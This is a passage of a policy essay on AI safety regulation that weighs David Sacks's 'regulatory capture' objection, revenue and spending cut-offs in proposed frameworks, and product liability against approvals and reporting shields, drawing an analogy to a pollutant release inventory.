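VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that large companies can afford such rules and start-ups cannot. Sacks argued that a big developer with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but that the approach fails for the many small custom models that businesses use.

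The detailed proposals exempt small companies, for which fixed costs would take a larger share of revenue. If testing and outside checks cost $5 million a year, an invented figure, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and half the revenue of one earning $10 million. Anthropic's 2026 framework covers only developers of very large models that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. For a company just over the revenue cut-off, $5 million is about 1% of its AI revenue. ARI's cut-off is lower, at $100 million a year spent on training.

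Sacks's objection would be much stronger if lawmakers dropped the spending cut-offs and covered any model with dangerous abilities, however cheaply it was trained. But keeping the cut-offs leaves out smaller models, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these, especially ones that people can download and alter. The inventory's thresholds involve the same trade-off, since they spare small plants the paperwork but leave people living nearby without figures for those plants' releases.

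Sacks would rely on product liability instead of approvals, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Companies could then test however they liked and pay for any harm they caused. But lawsuits can give companies a reason to publish low figures. Residents were suing over past exposure to ethylene oxide when companies revised their old reports downwards, so liability without outside checks might make published test results less reliable.

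Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), argues for both liability and regulation, and says that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. ARI agrees. Kolt and colleagues suggest shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, because developers may otherwise keep bad results to themselves. The two positions are compatible if the shield covers only the act of reporting. A developer would then face no penalty for publishing an alarming test result, but would still have to pay if it released the model carelessly and someone was hurt.
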